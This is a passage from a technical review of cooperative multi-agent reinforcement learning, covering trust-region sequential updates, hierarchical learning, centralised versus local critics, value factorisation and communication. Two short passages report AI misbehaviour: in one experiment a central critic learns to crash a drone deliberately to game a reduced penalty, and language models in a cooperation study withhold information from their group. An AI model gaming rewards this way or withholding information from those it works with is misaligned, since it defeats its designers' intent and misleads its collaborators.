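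They also repeated three of the noisier Q-learning tasks with 25 runs each. The return rose from 0.42 to 0.48 in foraging and from 57 to 64 in tag. Both gains are clearly larger than the error margins. In the warehouse it rose from 0.124 to 0.141, with a margin of about 0.016 on each figure. They describe all three gains as statistically significant, but the warehouse gain could easily be due to chance.

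The method helped most where centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) outperforms independent learning. It closed between 16% and 58% of the gap between the two, depending on the environment and the algorithm. The agents don't share observations, actions or policies, and only have to agree in advance on the two learning rates and when to switch.

### Updating in turn within a trust region

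Small steps are safer than full best responses, but they can still hurt the team when several agents take them at once. PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) keep each new policy close to the old one, within a *trust region*, because the training data came from the old policy. For a single agent, the theory behind TRPO guarantees that the return never falls. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which two agents each use their own trust region and this guarantee fails.

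Each agent draws a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the team's reward is the product of the two numbers. The agents can adjust only their means, which start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The trust region allows a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.5, which lets each mean move by at most 1. Agent 1's partner has a positive mean, so agent 1 does best by moving up to 0.75. Agent 2's partner has a negative mean, so agent 2 moves down to −0.75. Each move would have helped on its own, but together they lower the expected reward to −0.5625. If agent 1 moves first, the expected reward rises to 0.1875. Agent 2's partner then has a positive mean, so agent 2 moves up to 1.25, and the expected reward reaches 0.9375.

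To extend this to games with many states, Kuba and colleagues split the team's advantage, here the gain of a joint action over the current policy's average, into one part for each agent. For agents $i_1, \dots, i_n$ in any order,

$$A(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^{i_m}\big(s,\; a^{i_1}, \dots, a^{i_{m-1}},\; a^{i_m}\big)$$

Each term measures what agent $i_m$'s action adds, given the actions of the agents before it and averaging over the agents after it. In the game where the reward is 2 if both agents choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$ and 0 otherwise, two agents that choose at random average 0.75. If agent 1 commits to $a$, the average rises to 1, an advantage of 0.25. If agent 2 then also chooses $a$, the reward rises to 2, an advantage of 1. The two advantages add up to 1.25, which is the joint improvement from 0.75 to 2. This decomposition holds in any fully cooperative game, whereas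 methods such as QMIX restrict how the agents' values may combine.

The agents then update in a random order. Let $L^m$ be the expected advantage of agent $i_m$'s new policy, given the new policies of the agents before it. The new joint policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[L^m - C\, D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{i_m}, \bar\pi^{i_m})\Big], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

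where $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the agent's largest policy change in any state. Each agent maximises its own bracket. It can always make the bracket zero by keeping its old policy, so the sum can't be negative and the team's return can't fall. If every order has some chance of coming up, the policies approach Nash equilibria.

Agents that take turns learning can still settle on a poor equilibrium. In the game above, they drift to $b$ if they start out choosing $a$ less than a third of the time.

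This formula allows only tiny steps, because $C$ is 39,600 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages are at most 1. Kuba and colleagues therefore use two approximations. HATRPO limits the average divergence instead of penalising the largest one, and HAPPO clips the policy change as PPO does. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) later showed that both belong to a wider family of algorithms with the same two guarantees. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also gives a general theorem for this family. In practice, neural networks only estimate the advantages and training only partly optimises each step, so performance can still fall.

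Both algorithms need a lot of shared information. Agents train on a joint advantage estimate, which depends on the full state and on everyone's actions, so both algorithms are forms of CTDE. Each agent also needs information about how the agents before it have changed. The algorithms multiply those agents' ratios of new to old action probabilities and weight each recorded step by the product. This adds only one number per step, but like the importance weights for old records, that number becomes erratic when many agents contribute. For example, nine changes of 20% in the same direction give a weight of about 5.2 or 0.13. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) builds on the same scheme and has to estimate the same ratio.

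When agents act one after another, the update order can limit non-stationarity. *COSAC* (2026) updates agents in the order they act, so when an agent updates, only the agents before it have changed, and the agents after it still follow the policies that produced the data. Some other methods can't update agents in turn. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) requires all agents to update around one shared reference policy, which would shift each time an agent took its turn.

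Kuba and colleagues compared HATRPO and HAPPO with other methods on three StarCraft maps and on simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. Every method won all its StarCraft battles, so those maps couldn't show which was better. On the robots, HATRPO and HAPPO did better, and their lead grew with the number of agents. But the two closest competitors, IPPO and MAPPO, made all agents share one policy network. In the game with 0s and 1s, a shared policy earns at most an eighth of the best reward with four agents, because identical agents can't reliably split into two groups. The lead on the robots may therefore come as much from separate policies as from learning in turns.

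### Taking turns in a team of language models

In *SAT*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply sequential trust-region updates to teams of three language models that work without a coordinator. They collect one batch of answers at the start of each round and reuse it for all three updates. They cap each importance weight at 1 to limit its growth, which makes training steadier but biases the estimates. *SeeUPO* (2026) also uses sequential-update theory to train language-model agents.

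Xie and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much each round improves the team. If agent $i$'s policy may change by a divergence of at most $\delta_i$, the bound subtracts a penalty of

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, A_{\max} \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i}$$

for each agent. They also prove that one agent's update can't raise the return by more than $\frac{A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\delta_i}$. Dividing the penalty by this limit gives $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. For any discount rate above 0.5, the penalty is larger than the greatest possible gain, however small the update, and the bound can never confirm an improvement. The bound from Kuba and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because its penalty is proportional to $\delta$ and not to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so it shrinks faster than the gain as the steps get smaller.

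The experimental results are also hard to interpret. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the team of three 4-billion-parameter models scored 86.3% according to the results table but 70.3% according to the accompanying text. The much larger Qwen3-32B scored 81.4%, so the claim that the small team beat it holds only if the table is correct.

Xie and colleagues' method for replacing an agent is useful for loose coupling because the other agents don't have to retrain. When engineers swap in a stronger model, they first blend its policy with the old agent's so that the blended policy stays within the trust region. Xie and colleagues report that swapping in two 8-billion-parameter models raised the agents' combined score by 10.4%.

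### Slowing the upper level

The natural choice is for workers to learn fast and the manager slowly, so that workers can adapt to one set of instructions before it changes. Learning slowly is different from *acting* less often, as the upper agents do in the one-two-four team. *CHMAS* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the learning speeds by updating the upper level only once every $N_f$ lower-level episodes.

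In this design, a central upper level observes the states of all agents and of the environment, and sends each lower agent its own guidance. Lower agents observe only their own state, their neighbours' states and the guidance. The upper level's reward is a team-wide reward plus $\lambda$ times the lower agents' total reward, much as CHER adds the worker's return to the manager's. The guidance stays fixed between upper-level updates, so changes from above don't disturb the lower agents during that time.

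Wang and colleagues prove that after $K$ upper-level updates, the smallest expected squared gradient of the upper level's objective so far is

$$\min_{k \le K} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla J^{\text{upper}}(\theta_k)\big\|^2 = O\!\left(\frac{\log K}{\sqrt{K}}\right)$$

A small gradient means that the upper level has come close to a point where small changes no longer help, which may or may not be a good policy. Besides the usual smoothness and bounded noise, the proof makes several strong assumptions:

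- The overall objective is a sum of separate upper-level and lower-level objectives, each evaluated with the other level held fixed.
- Each lower agent's gradient is large whenever its return is far from the best possible, so it can't get stuck at a poor policy.
- Each round of lower-level training starts close to the lower level's optimum, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.
- The lower agents update one after another, although the published algorithm updates them in parallel.
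- The upper level's gradient changes only gradually as the lower agents' parameters change.

Together these assumptions rule out traps like the climbing game, and most of the difficulty that peers cause one another.

The proof also sets $N_f = c\sqrt{K}$ for a constant $c$, so the waiting time grows with the planned length of training. The lower agents' steps shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so they need about $\sqrt{K}$ episodes to make steady progress in each round. With $c = 1$ and $K = 10{,}000$, the upper level waits 100 episodes for each update, and the whole run takes a million episodes. Raising $K$ to a million would cut $\log K/\sqrt{K}$ by a factor of about 6.7 but take a billion episodes. That may be practical if the lower level learns in a simulator, but it usually wouldn't be for physical robots.

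Wang and colleagues tested the design on a 25 by 25 grid where four agents forage for resources. The upper level assigns each agent a 9 by 9 region. It receives a reward when the team visits new cells, and lower agents receive a small penalty for leaving their regions. With $N_f = 5$ and 400 episodes, the upper level made 80 updates. Over five runs, its return rose from −10 to about 15, and the lower level's return rose from −80 to about −10. The upper level learned to assign regions that didn't overlap.

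This shows that the two levels can learn together in a small task, but it is weak evidence for the slow schedule. Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with updating both levels after every episode, so we don't know whether the delay helped. Both levels used deep Q-networks, but the theorem covers only policy gradients. The upper level also takes in all 625 cells and every agent's state, so the design still depends on a central learner whose input grows with the team.

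### When the follower sees the leader's choice

All the schemes so far change the speed or order of learning. *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (Kao, Wei and Subramanian, 2022) instead uses the order in which agents act. A leader chooses one of $A$ actions. A follower sees that choice and picks one of $B$ actions, but the leader doesn't see the follower's choice. Both then receive the same reward.

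The simplest version has no states, so each round is a separate choice. The follower knows what the leader has done, so it faces a fixed problem for each of the leader's actions. In the climbing game, when the leader plays A, the follower can learn to answer with A, for a payoff of 11, without averaging over what the leader might have played. As the follower learns this, the leader's average payoff for A rises towards 11, which removes the trap.

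The leader only has to keep trying each action long enough for the follower to find its best reply. It adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. For a learner on its own, the bonus after $n$ tries would be proportional to $\sqrt{1/n}$. Kao and colleagues make it proportional to $\sqrt{B/n}$, where $B$ is the number of follower actions. With 25 follower actions, the bonus is five times as large and takes 25 times as many tries to fall to the same level. This addresses the problem of a manager abandoning a good goal before the worker has learned to reach it. The leader needs to know roughly how quickly the follower's algorithm learns, but it doesn't have to track the follower's progress.

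*Regret* is the total reward that the team loses compared with always playing the best joint action. Over $T$ rounds, Kao and colleagues prove a regret of

$$\tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{ABT}\big)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With ten actions each, that is about 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over a million, ignoring constants. Apart from the hidden factors, not even a central controller that chose both actions could guarantee a better rate. The comparison is with the best joint action, which makes this a stronger guarantee than the Nash equilibria of sequential updates.

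The method extends to several followers, but only if each follower's reward depends on the leader's action and its own, not on what the other followers do, so it doesn't cover robots that can get in one another's way. It also extends to deeper hierarchies, where each agent sees the choices of all the agents above it, but the regret then grows exponentially with the number of levels.

Tasks with changing states are harder because the follower's results also depend on what the leader will do later. Kao and colleagues considered giving both agents larger bonuses to compensate for each other's mistakes. This would multiply the regret over $H$ steps by $(AB)^{H/2}$, which is almost ten million when each agent has five actions and there are ten steps. In their algorithm, the follower instead computes the best joint policy and plays its own part, even if the leader does something else. The leader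 uses a larger bonus so that its estimates are always at least as optimistic as the follower's.

With $S$ states and $T$ episodes, the regret is then at most $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{H^7 S^2 ABT})$, while no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of $\sqrt{H^2 SABT}$. Both bounds grow at the same rate with the number of actions and episodes, but the upper bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{H^5 S}$, which is about 3,000 for $H=10$ steps and $S=100$ states. Kao and colleagues leave open whether anyone can narrow this gap while the agents still learn separately.

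## Why centralised training struggles as agents are added

Several of the methods described so far need a trainer with access to the whole team. QMIX combines the agents' values in a central network, HATRPO and HAPPO train on a joint advantage estimate, and the upper level of CHMAS observes every agent. Researchers often say that this kind of training doesn't scale, but they may mean any of four problems: the number of joint actions multiplies, a central critic gets larger and its signal gets noisier, learning may take far more episodes, and someone has to collect data from every agent.

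### Joint actions multiply

If each of $n$ agents has five actions, the team has $5^n$ joint actions. The table compares this number with the size of a central critic's input, assuming that each agent contributes 20 numbers for its observation and five to encode its action.

| Robots | Joint actions | Central critic's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 250 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 500 |
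| 40 | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 1,000 |

A single central policy network takes in every agent's observations and has one output for each joint action. Papoudakis and colleagues note that its input therefore grows linearly with the number of agents, while its output grows exponentially. A central Q-learner has the same problem. If 20 robots each have five possible actions, a computer checking a million joint actions a second would need about three years to find the best one for a single state.

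Actor-critic methods avoid most of this because their critic takes the joint action as an input and evaluates only the actions the agents took, without listing the alternatives. A central controller can also choose the robots' actions one after another, basing each choice on the earlier ones. Twenty robots then require 20 choices among five actions each, but they must stay connected to the controller while they run.

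### A critic that sees everyone

The critic's inputs in the table grow linearly, which is the favourable case. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the features a central critic needs can grow exponentially if it has to represent combinations of the agents' actions. Some methods, such as MADDPG, also train a separate central critic for each agent, so 40 robots would need 40 critics with 1,000 inputs each.

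A central critic can also make each agent's gradient noisier. In the climbing game, central and local critics gave each agent the same average gradient. Lyu and colleagues prove that this holds in general once the critics have converged, and that the gradient from a central critic has at least as much variance as the gradient from a local one.

A central critic can give an agent noisier value estimates than a local one. "Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" illustrates this with two agents making breakfast. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other two combinations earn nothing. If agent 2 picks milk or vodka at random, agent 1's local critic always values cereal at 1.5. The central critic is given agent 2's choice, so it values cereal at 3 half the time and at 0 the other half. The average is still 1.5, but the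 variance is 2.25 instead of zero. Agent 1 can't use the extra information, because it has to choose before agent 2's choice is known. Variance also rises if the critic receives observations that the agent doesn't.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, bound how much variance the other agents can add. If $g_C^i$ is agent $i$'s gradient estimate with an exact central critic and $g_D^i$ its estimate with an exact local one, then

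$$\operatorname{Var}[g_C^i] - \operatorname{Var}[g_D^i] \;\le\; (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Here $B_i$ is the maximum size of the gradient of agent $i$'s log-probabilities, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any agent's choice of action can move the team's value from that agent's average. The bound grows linearly with the number of agents, so it is 13 times as high for 40 agents as for four.

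A simple example, added here, reaches that linear rate. Each of $n$ agents picks +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, and the team's reward is the sum. Agent 1 should learn that +1 is better by 2. Its local critic gives exactly +1 or −1, but the central critic gives the team's total, which includes noise of variance $n-1$ from the other agents. With 40 agents, the noise has a standard deviation of 6.2, so agent 1 must average 13 times as many samples as it would in a four-agent team to get an equally accurate estimate.

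COMA, a 2018 method, removes this noise by subtracting a *counterfactual baseline*, the average value over agent $i$'s own possible actions while the others' actions stay as they were:

$$A^i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(s,b)\, Q\big(s, \langle b, \mathbf{a}_{-i}\rangle\big)$$

In the coin example, the other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, leaving exactly +1 or −1. The calculation needs one critic evaluation for each of the agent's own actions, not for each joint action. Kuba and colleagues prove that with this baseline, the bound on the added variance no longer depends on $n$.

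COMA's gradient estimates can still be noisy because of the agent's own exploration. In a numerical example from Kuba and colleagues, an agent picks three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their values are 2, 1 and 100. COMA subtracts the probability-weighted average, 11.7, as a baseline, and the gradient's variance is 1,015. The baseline that minimises this variance gives more weight to actions that move the policy further, which here are the rare ones. This baseline is 43.7 and reduces the variance to 673. Adding it made COMA and multi-agent PPO more stable in StarCraft battles and helped multi-agent PPO on simulated robots.

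A good baseline removes the part of the extra variance that grows with the team, which weakens the variance argument against central critics. A local critic's training targets also shift unpredictably as peers it cannot observe act and learn, whereas a central critic can distinguish situations in which those peers behave differently. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off between more bias with local critics and more variance with central ones.

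Giving the critic the true state can also hurt training when the agents see only part of it. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that such critics can add both bias and variance compared with critics that use the agents' histories. Suppose two agents can listen for noises before deciding which of two doors hides a tiger. The true state includes the tiger's position but not what the agents have heard, which their chance of choosing well depends on. A critic given only the state has to average over cases where the agents have listened carefully and cases where they haven't listened at all.

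### How many episodes the agents need

Even with unlimited computing power, a learner that estimates the whole game needs data on every joint action in every state, so the number of episodes it requires grows with the product of the agents' action counts. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) call this the *curse of multiagents* in *V-Learning*. Their method avoids it by letting agents learn independently, provided that the agents aim for something weaker than a Nash equilibrium.

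That weaker aim is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal and no agent could gain by ignoring the signal and committing to another policy in advance. In a *correlated equilibrium*, no agent could gain even by changing its action after learning which action the signal assigns it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

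In V-learning, each agent keeps one value for each state and step, and no values for actions. On its $t$-th visit to state $s$ at step $h$ of an episode with $H$ steps, it does the following:

1. It picks an action from its current policy for that state and step, and observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It updates the state's value by

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\big(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}$$

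where $\beta_t$ is a bonus that encourages exploration. It then caps the value at the largest reward still obtainable.

3. It passes the action and its result to an *adversarial bandit* algorithm, which returns an updated policy for that state and step.

V-learning copes with non-stationarity by using an adversarial bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among a few actions and does almost as well as the best single action in hindsight, even if an opponent sets the rewards. It therefore doesn't need the other agents to keep their policies fixed.

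If $A$ is the largest number of actions that any one agent has, $S$ the number of states and $\epsilon$ the permitted error, V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium within

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^5 S A}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes. The best earlier method needed on the order of $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\epsilon^2$. For 20 agents with five actions each, 100 states, ten steps and an error of 1 on returns of up to 10, V-learning's formula gives 50 million episodes and the earlier one about $10^{22}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of agents enters V-learning's bound only through a logarithm. A full correlated equilibrium costs another factor of $A$. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, independently reached the same rate for the coarse version.

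V-learning finds Nash equilibria only in two-player zero-sum games. For general games, Song and colleagues cite a proof that any algorithm may need exponentially many samples to find even an approximate Nash equilibrium. This holds even for games with a single step, two actions per player and no noise in the rewards.

The weaker equilibrium can be of little use to a team. Suppose 20 robots each choose one of five switch positions, and the team earns 1 for a single secret combination and nothing otherwise. If at least two robots are in the wrong position, no robot can earn anything by changing alone, so the team is at a Nash equilibrium that earns nothing. V-learning could stop there and still satisfy its guarantee. It avoids the exponential growth partly because it doesn't have to find the best joint action.

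V-learning also has practical drawbacks. Every agent must see the full state. Before the agents use what they have learned, they need one broadcast of a shared random seed, so that they all replay policies from the same moments in training. Each agent therefore has to store its policies from the whole run, which takes about 250 billion numbers in the example above, by Jin and colleagues' formula. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extends the approach from tables to function approximation, which large problems need. How quickly decentralised learners reach equilibria in games with many states is still an open question, according to *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025).

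Teams with a shared reward and a visible state are Markov potential games, which are easier to solve than the general case. Song and colleagues find an approximate Nash equilibrium in such games by reducing the problem to repeated single-agent learning. The number of episodes needed grows with the *sum* of the action counts, which is 100 for the 20 robots, multiplied by the range of the potential function, which can also grow with the size of the team. But the team might still settle on an equilibrium like the worthless ones in the switch game.

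### Someone has to collect the data

A central trainer needs every agent's observations, actions and rewards in one place. This is easy in a simulator, where one program runs all the agents, but harder with real machines. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe 2013 work by Kar and colleagues on agents with limited energy, for which constantly reporting to a remote central unit was impractical. Companies whose delivery robots share a pavement might also refuse to hand over their data, even if sending it were easy.

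Maisonhaute and colleagues also point out that CTDE requires a separate training phase. If agents keep learning while they work, engineers can never discard the critic. They can collect data from the field and periodically retrain the team in a simulator, but the agents then adapt only as often as the engineers retrain them, and how well they adapt is limited by how closely the simulator matches reality.

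A standard critic is also tightly coupled to the makeup of its team. One built for 40 robots has no inputs for a forty-first, and if one robot gets a new sensor, the critic needs retraining even though the other 39 robots haven't changed.

### Splitting the team's value

*Value factorisation*, the approach behind QMIX, keeps the central trainer but makes joint actions manageable. VDN (value decomposition networks) adds up the agents' separate values $Q_i$, while QMIX combines them with a neural network:

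$$Q_{\text{VDN}} = \sum_i Q_i, \qquad Q_{\text{QMIX}} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n, s) \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The condition on $f$, called *monotonicity*, is that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. QMIX enforces it by keeping the combining network's weights non-negative. Monotonicity lets each agent pick its own best action, so 20 robots compare 100 numbers in total instead of $9.5 \times 10^{13}$.

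QMIX can represent more than VDN. If a team earns 1 only when two agents both push a box, the payoff is monotonic but isn't a sum of separate contributions, so QMIX can represent it and VDN can't. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar example.

The original paper, *QMIX* (2018), acknowledges that neither method can represent a game in which one agent's best action depends on what another does in the same step. The earlier three-action game, in which both agents should choose A, is an example. In the table, the figure in brackets after each true payoff is the best monotonic approximation, calculated for this report on the assumption that training covers all nine joint actions equally.

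| Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **3** (−4.2) | −6 (−4.2) | −6 (−4.2) |
| B | −6 (−4.2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| C | −6 (−4.2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

No exact fit exists. If agent 1's own values rank A at least as high as B, monotonicity requires the team's value for A with B to be at least that for B with B, but the true payoffs are −6 and 0. If agent 1's values rank B above A, the team's value for B with A must be at least that for A with A, but those payoffs are −6 and 3. The closest fit ranks A below B and C, so both agents choose B or C and receive a payoff of 0. VDN has the same problem, with a value of about −3.7 for A with A.

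*QR-MIX* (2020) describes both methods failing in the same way on a table with payoffs of 12, −12 and 0. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) argues that more computing power, more exploration or a larger network would not remove the problem, because the monotonicity condition itself causes it. *MAVEN* (2019) notes that QMIX can still pick the right actions when its value estimates are wrong, but also constructs games where it picks the wrong ones.

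*Weighted QMIX* addresses this by giving more weight in training to the better joint actions. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops the condition and lets the network combine the values in any way. The network can then represent every payoff table, but its design no longer guarantees that the agents' separate choices form the best joint action.

How much this matters depends on the task. Two robots choosing between two landmarks at the same instant face this kind of game, because each robot's best choice depends on the other's. If they can see each other's positions and take many small steps, each can react to where the other is heading, so its best choice in any single step depends much less on what the other does in that step.

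### Sharing networks and averaging over peers

Parameter sharing trains one policy network on every agent's experience, so the network doesn't grow with the team and each agent benefits from what the others have tried. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that the agents have to be alike. But identical agents can't reliably take different roles, as the team that had to split its 0s and 1s showed. Engineers often add the agent's number to the network's input so it can treat agents differently. The trainer still has to pool every agent's data.

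*Mean-field approximation* goes further and replaces the other agents by their average behaviour. Instead of a value for every joint action, agent $i$ learns

$$Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a)$$

where $\bar a$ is the share of the other agents that chose each action. If the peers are interchangeable, this loses nothing. For 20 agents with five actions each, the 19 peers can choose in $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ ways, but those ways produce only 8,855 different sets of shares. Many methods also replace the actual shares by their expected values, which works best in large groups. If each peer goes north with probability 0.3, the actual share varies by about 0.05 around that figure with 100 peers and by about 0.23 with four.

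When an agent averages over its peers, it no longer knows which peer did what. That may be acceptable for a driver in city traffic or a trader in a large market. It could be disastrous for a warehouse robot, because the one robot coming round the corner matters far more than the average of the other 39. An agent can average over only its nearest neighbours instead, but then someone has to decide which neighbours matter.

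In a related class of games, called *aggregative games*, the other players affect an agent only through a total or average of their actions. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) proves that decentralised learners can find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in these games. Using the average in place of individual actions causes no error here, because the games are defined in terms of it.

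### Critics over groups

A designer can also assign one critic to each group of agents, instead of one to each agent or one to the whole team. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel and Meeß, 2026) calls a critic that evaluates a group a *lead critic*. If 40 robots formed ten groups of four, each group's critic would need 100 inputs instead of 1,000, but no critic would detect a problem between two groups.

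In Eckel and Meeß's method, HLC, several critics train each agent, one critic at a time, starting with the agent's local critic and ending with the one that covers the most agents. After each update the agent picks a new action, so the next critic evaluates the updated policy. The next agent then goes through the same sequence. When Eckel and Meeß averaged the critics' gradients instead, learning was slower and less steady.

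The experiments compared HLC with HASAC, which has one central critic, and with independent learners that use the same algorithm, soft actor-critic. Each result comes from five runs. In a task where three or eight simulated drones escort a moving target, HLC did best and the independent learners also did well. HASAC struggled with three drones, and with eight it learned little more than how to avoid crashing. On Simple Spread, where most of the reward depends on the whole team, HASAC did better than the independent learners and about as well as HLC.

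One variant shows how a team reward can mislead a central critic. Any crash ended the episode, and Eckel and Meeß lowered the crash penalty from 500 to 320. If one of eight drones crashed immediately, the team's total reward was about −320, or −40 per drone, whereas each drone could lose up to 200 by flying badly for a full episode. HASAC soon learned to crash immediately. HLC and the independent learners also had individual rewards, which penalised the drone that crashed.

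It is hard to credit HLC's lead to its critics alone, because HASAC trained on the team's total reward. The comparison therefore changes both the critic's inputs and the reward it learns from. HLC also used a more elaborate policy network, although it still beat both competitors with a plain one. Eckel and Meeß describe the tested system as learning from local and centralised critics, so the results don't show whether critics over small groups could replace a central one. HLC also takes longer to train, because each agent needs several updates in sequence.

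### Whether centralisation pays

The best-known evidence against centralisation comes from StarCraft. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent learns a value function from its own observations. They found that IPPO, with little tuning, matched or beat the leading methods that learn a joint value, and they suggest that it may be robust to some kinds of non-stationarity.

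PPO's clipping is one plausible reason. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), which uses IPPO for teams of unlike agents, writes each agent's objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the new to the old probability of an action and $A$ is the agent's own estimate of its advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an agent that picks a good action half the time gains nothing in this objective by raising the probability above 60% in one round. If every agent changes slowly, each one's peers are easier to learn alongside.

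MAPPO, the centralised counterpart of IPPO, clips in the same way, but its critic uses information from the whole team. Comparing the two therefore isolates the critic's effect better than comparing IPPO with QMIX, which is a different kind of algorithm. MAPPO and IPPO both won every StarCraft battle in the tests of HATRPO and HAPPO.

Lyu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, using basic actor-critic methods that differed only in the critic. They generally ran each version 20 times.

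| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| StarCraft, predator and prey, and several others | Little difference |
| Two agents choosing doors, with a tiger behind one | Local critics did better. With a central critic, the agents gave up listening and agreed on a door in advance |
| Two agents cleaning a maze | Local critics did better. With a central critic, both agents took the same path instead of splitting up |
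| Catching a moving target together | The central critic fell behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 |
| Pushing a heavy box to a goal | Both versions settled for the near goal, worth 10, instead of the far one, worth 100 |

These results suggest that a central critic often adds little and sometimes does harm. However, the last two rows don't show what happens as teams grow, because the target task enlarged the grid, not the team. Centralisation also helps in some cases, since CTDE kept part of its lead even over the multi-timescale method of Nekoei and colleagues.

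Most of the recent experiments discussed here also involve small teams. HLC's largest team had eight drones in 2026, and the teams trained that year with CHMAS and with Guo and colleagues' method were smaller. A centralised method handled the most agents. Sable, which Mahjoub and colleagues published in 2025, worked in environments with more than a thousand agents, and its memory use grew only linearly with the number of agents. It processes the agents as a sequence, much as a language model processes words, so it never has to list the joint actions.

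### Which limits are mathematical

In the switch game with 20 robots, if only one of the $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ combinations earns a reward and the others give no hint, any method has to try about half of them on average before it finds the right one. Decentralised learners can't do better, since they face the same combinations with less information. The exponential lower bound for Nash equilibria also applies to every algorithm.

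Both results concern the worst case. Real tasks usually give some reward for partial success, and most agents affect only a few others. Factorisation, mean-field methods and sequential choice all exploit structure of this kind, and they fail when the task lacks the structure they assume. The number of joint actions therefore only stops a learner that has to treat each one separately.

A critic's growing input and noisy gradients are mostly engineering problems. Better baselines and network designs have already reduced both, and Sable suggests that a single program can train very large teams when it controls the whole simulation. Collecting the data is also a practical limit, but a better central algorithm can't remove it because it depends on who owns the agents, what connects them and whether they keep learning after deployment.

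## What communication buys and what it costs

When no central trainer can collect all the agents' data, the agents can still share some of it with each other. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the messages contain and how many the team needs.

### What a message can supply

A message can carry an observation that the receiver lacks. Suppose three robots each sense which of two aisles is blocked, and each is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent and they go by the majority, they are right 94% of the time.

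Agents can also communicate their intended actions. In the breakfast game, an agent that couldn't see its partner's random choice of drink did best by choosing cereal, for an average reward of 1.5. If the partner announces the drink first, the agent can always match it, for a reward of 3 or 1, and the average rises to 2. This works only if the partner then chooses the drink it announced.

During training, messages can also carry learning updates, such as new critic parameters. Robot 1 can then adjust to a change in robot 2's policy without first discovering it through collisions.

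Messages don't give agents a shared objective. If two robots each earn a private reward for having the northern landmark to themselves, each gains by announcing that it is going there, whether or not it goes, so both learn to ignore the announcements. Instructions also don't give the receiver skills it lacks, so an unreliable worker will keep missing its goal however clearly the manager specifies it.

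*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* separates failures to cooperate from lack of competence in eight language models told to maximise the group's revenue. It does this by automating one side of the communication. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group performance, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and small incentives to share improved their results. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence.

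### When the meaning of a message changes

In many learned systems, messages start as arbitrary signals, like the commands in Dayan and Hinton's maze, and acquire meaning through rewards. The receiver has to infer what the sender saw. If the sender sends message $m$ after observation $o$ with probability $\pi_s(o, m)$, then

$$P(o \mid m) = \frac{P(o)\,\pi_s(o,m)}{\sum_{o'} P(o')\,\pi_s(o',m)}$$

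The sender's policy appears in this formula, so the meaning of $m$ changes whenever the sender learns.

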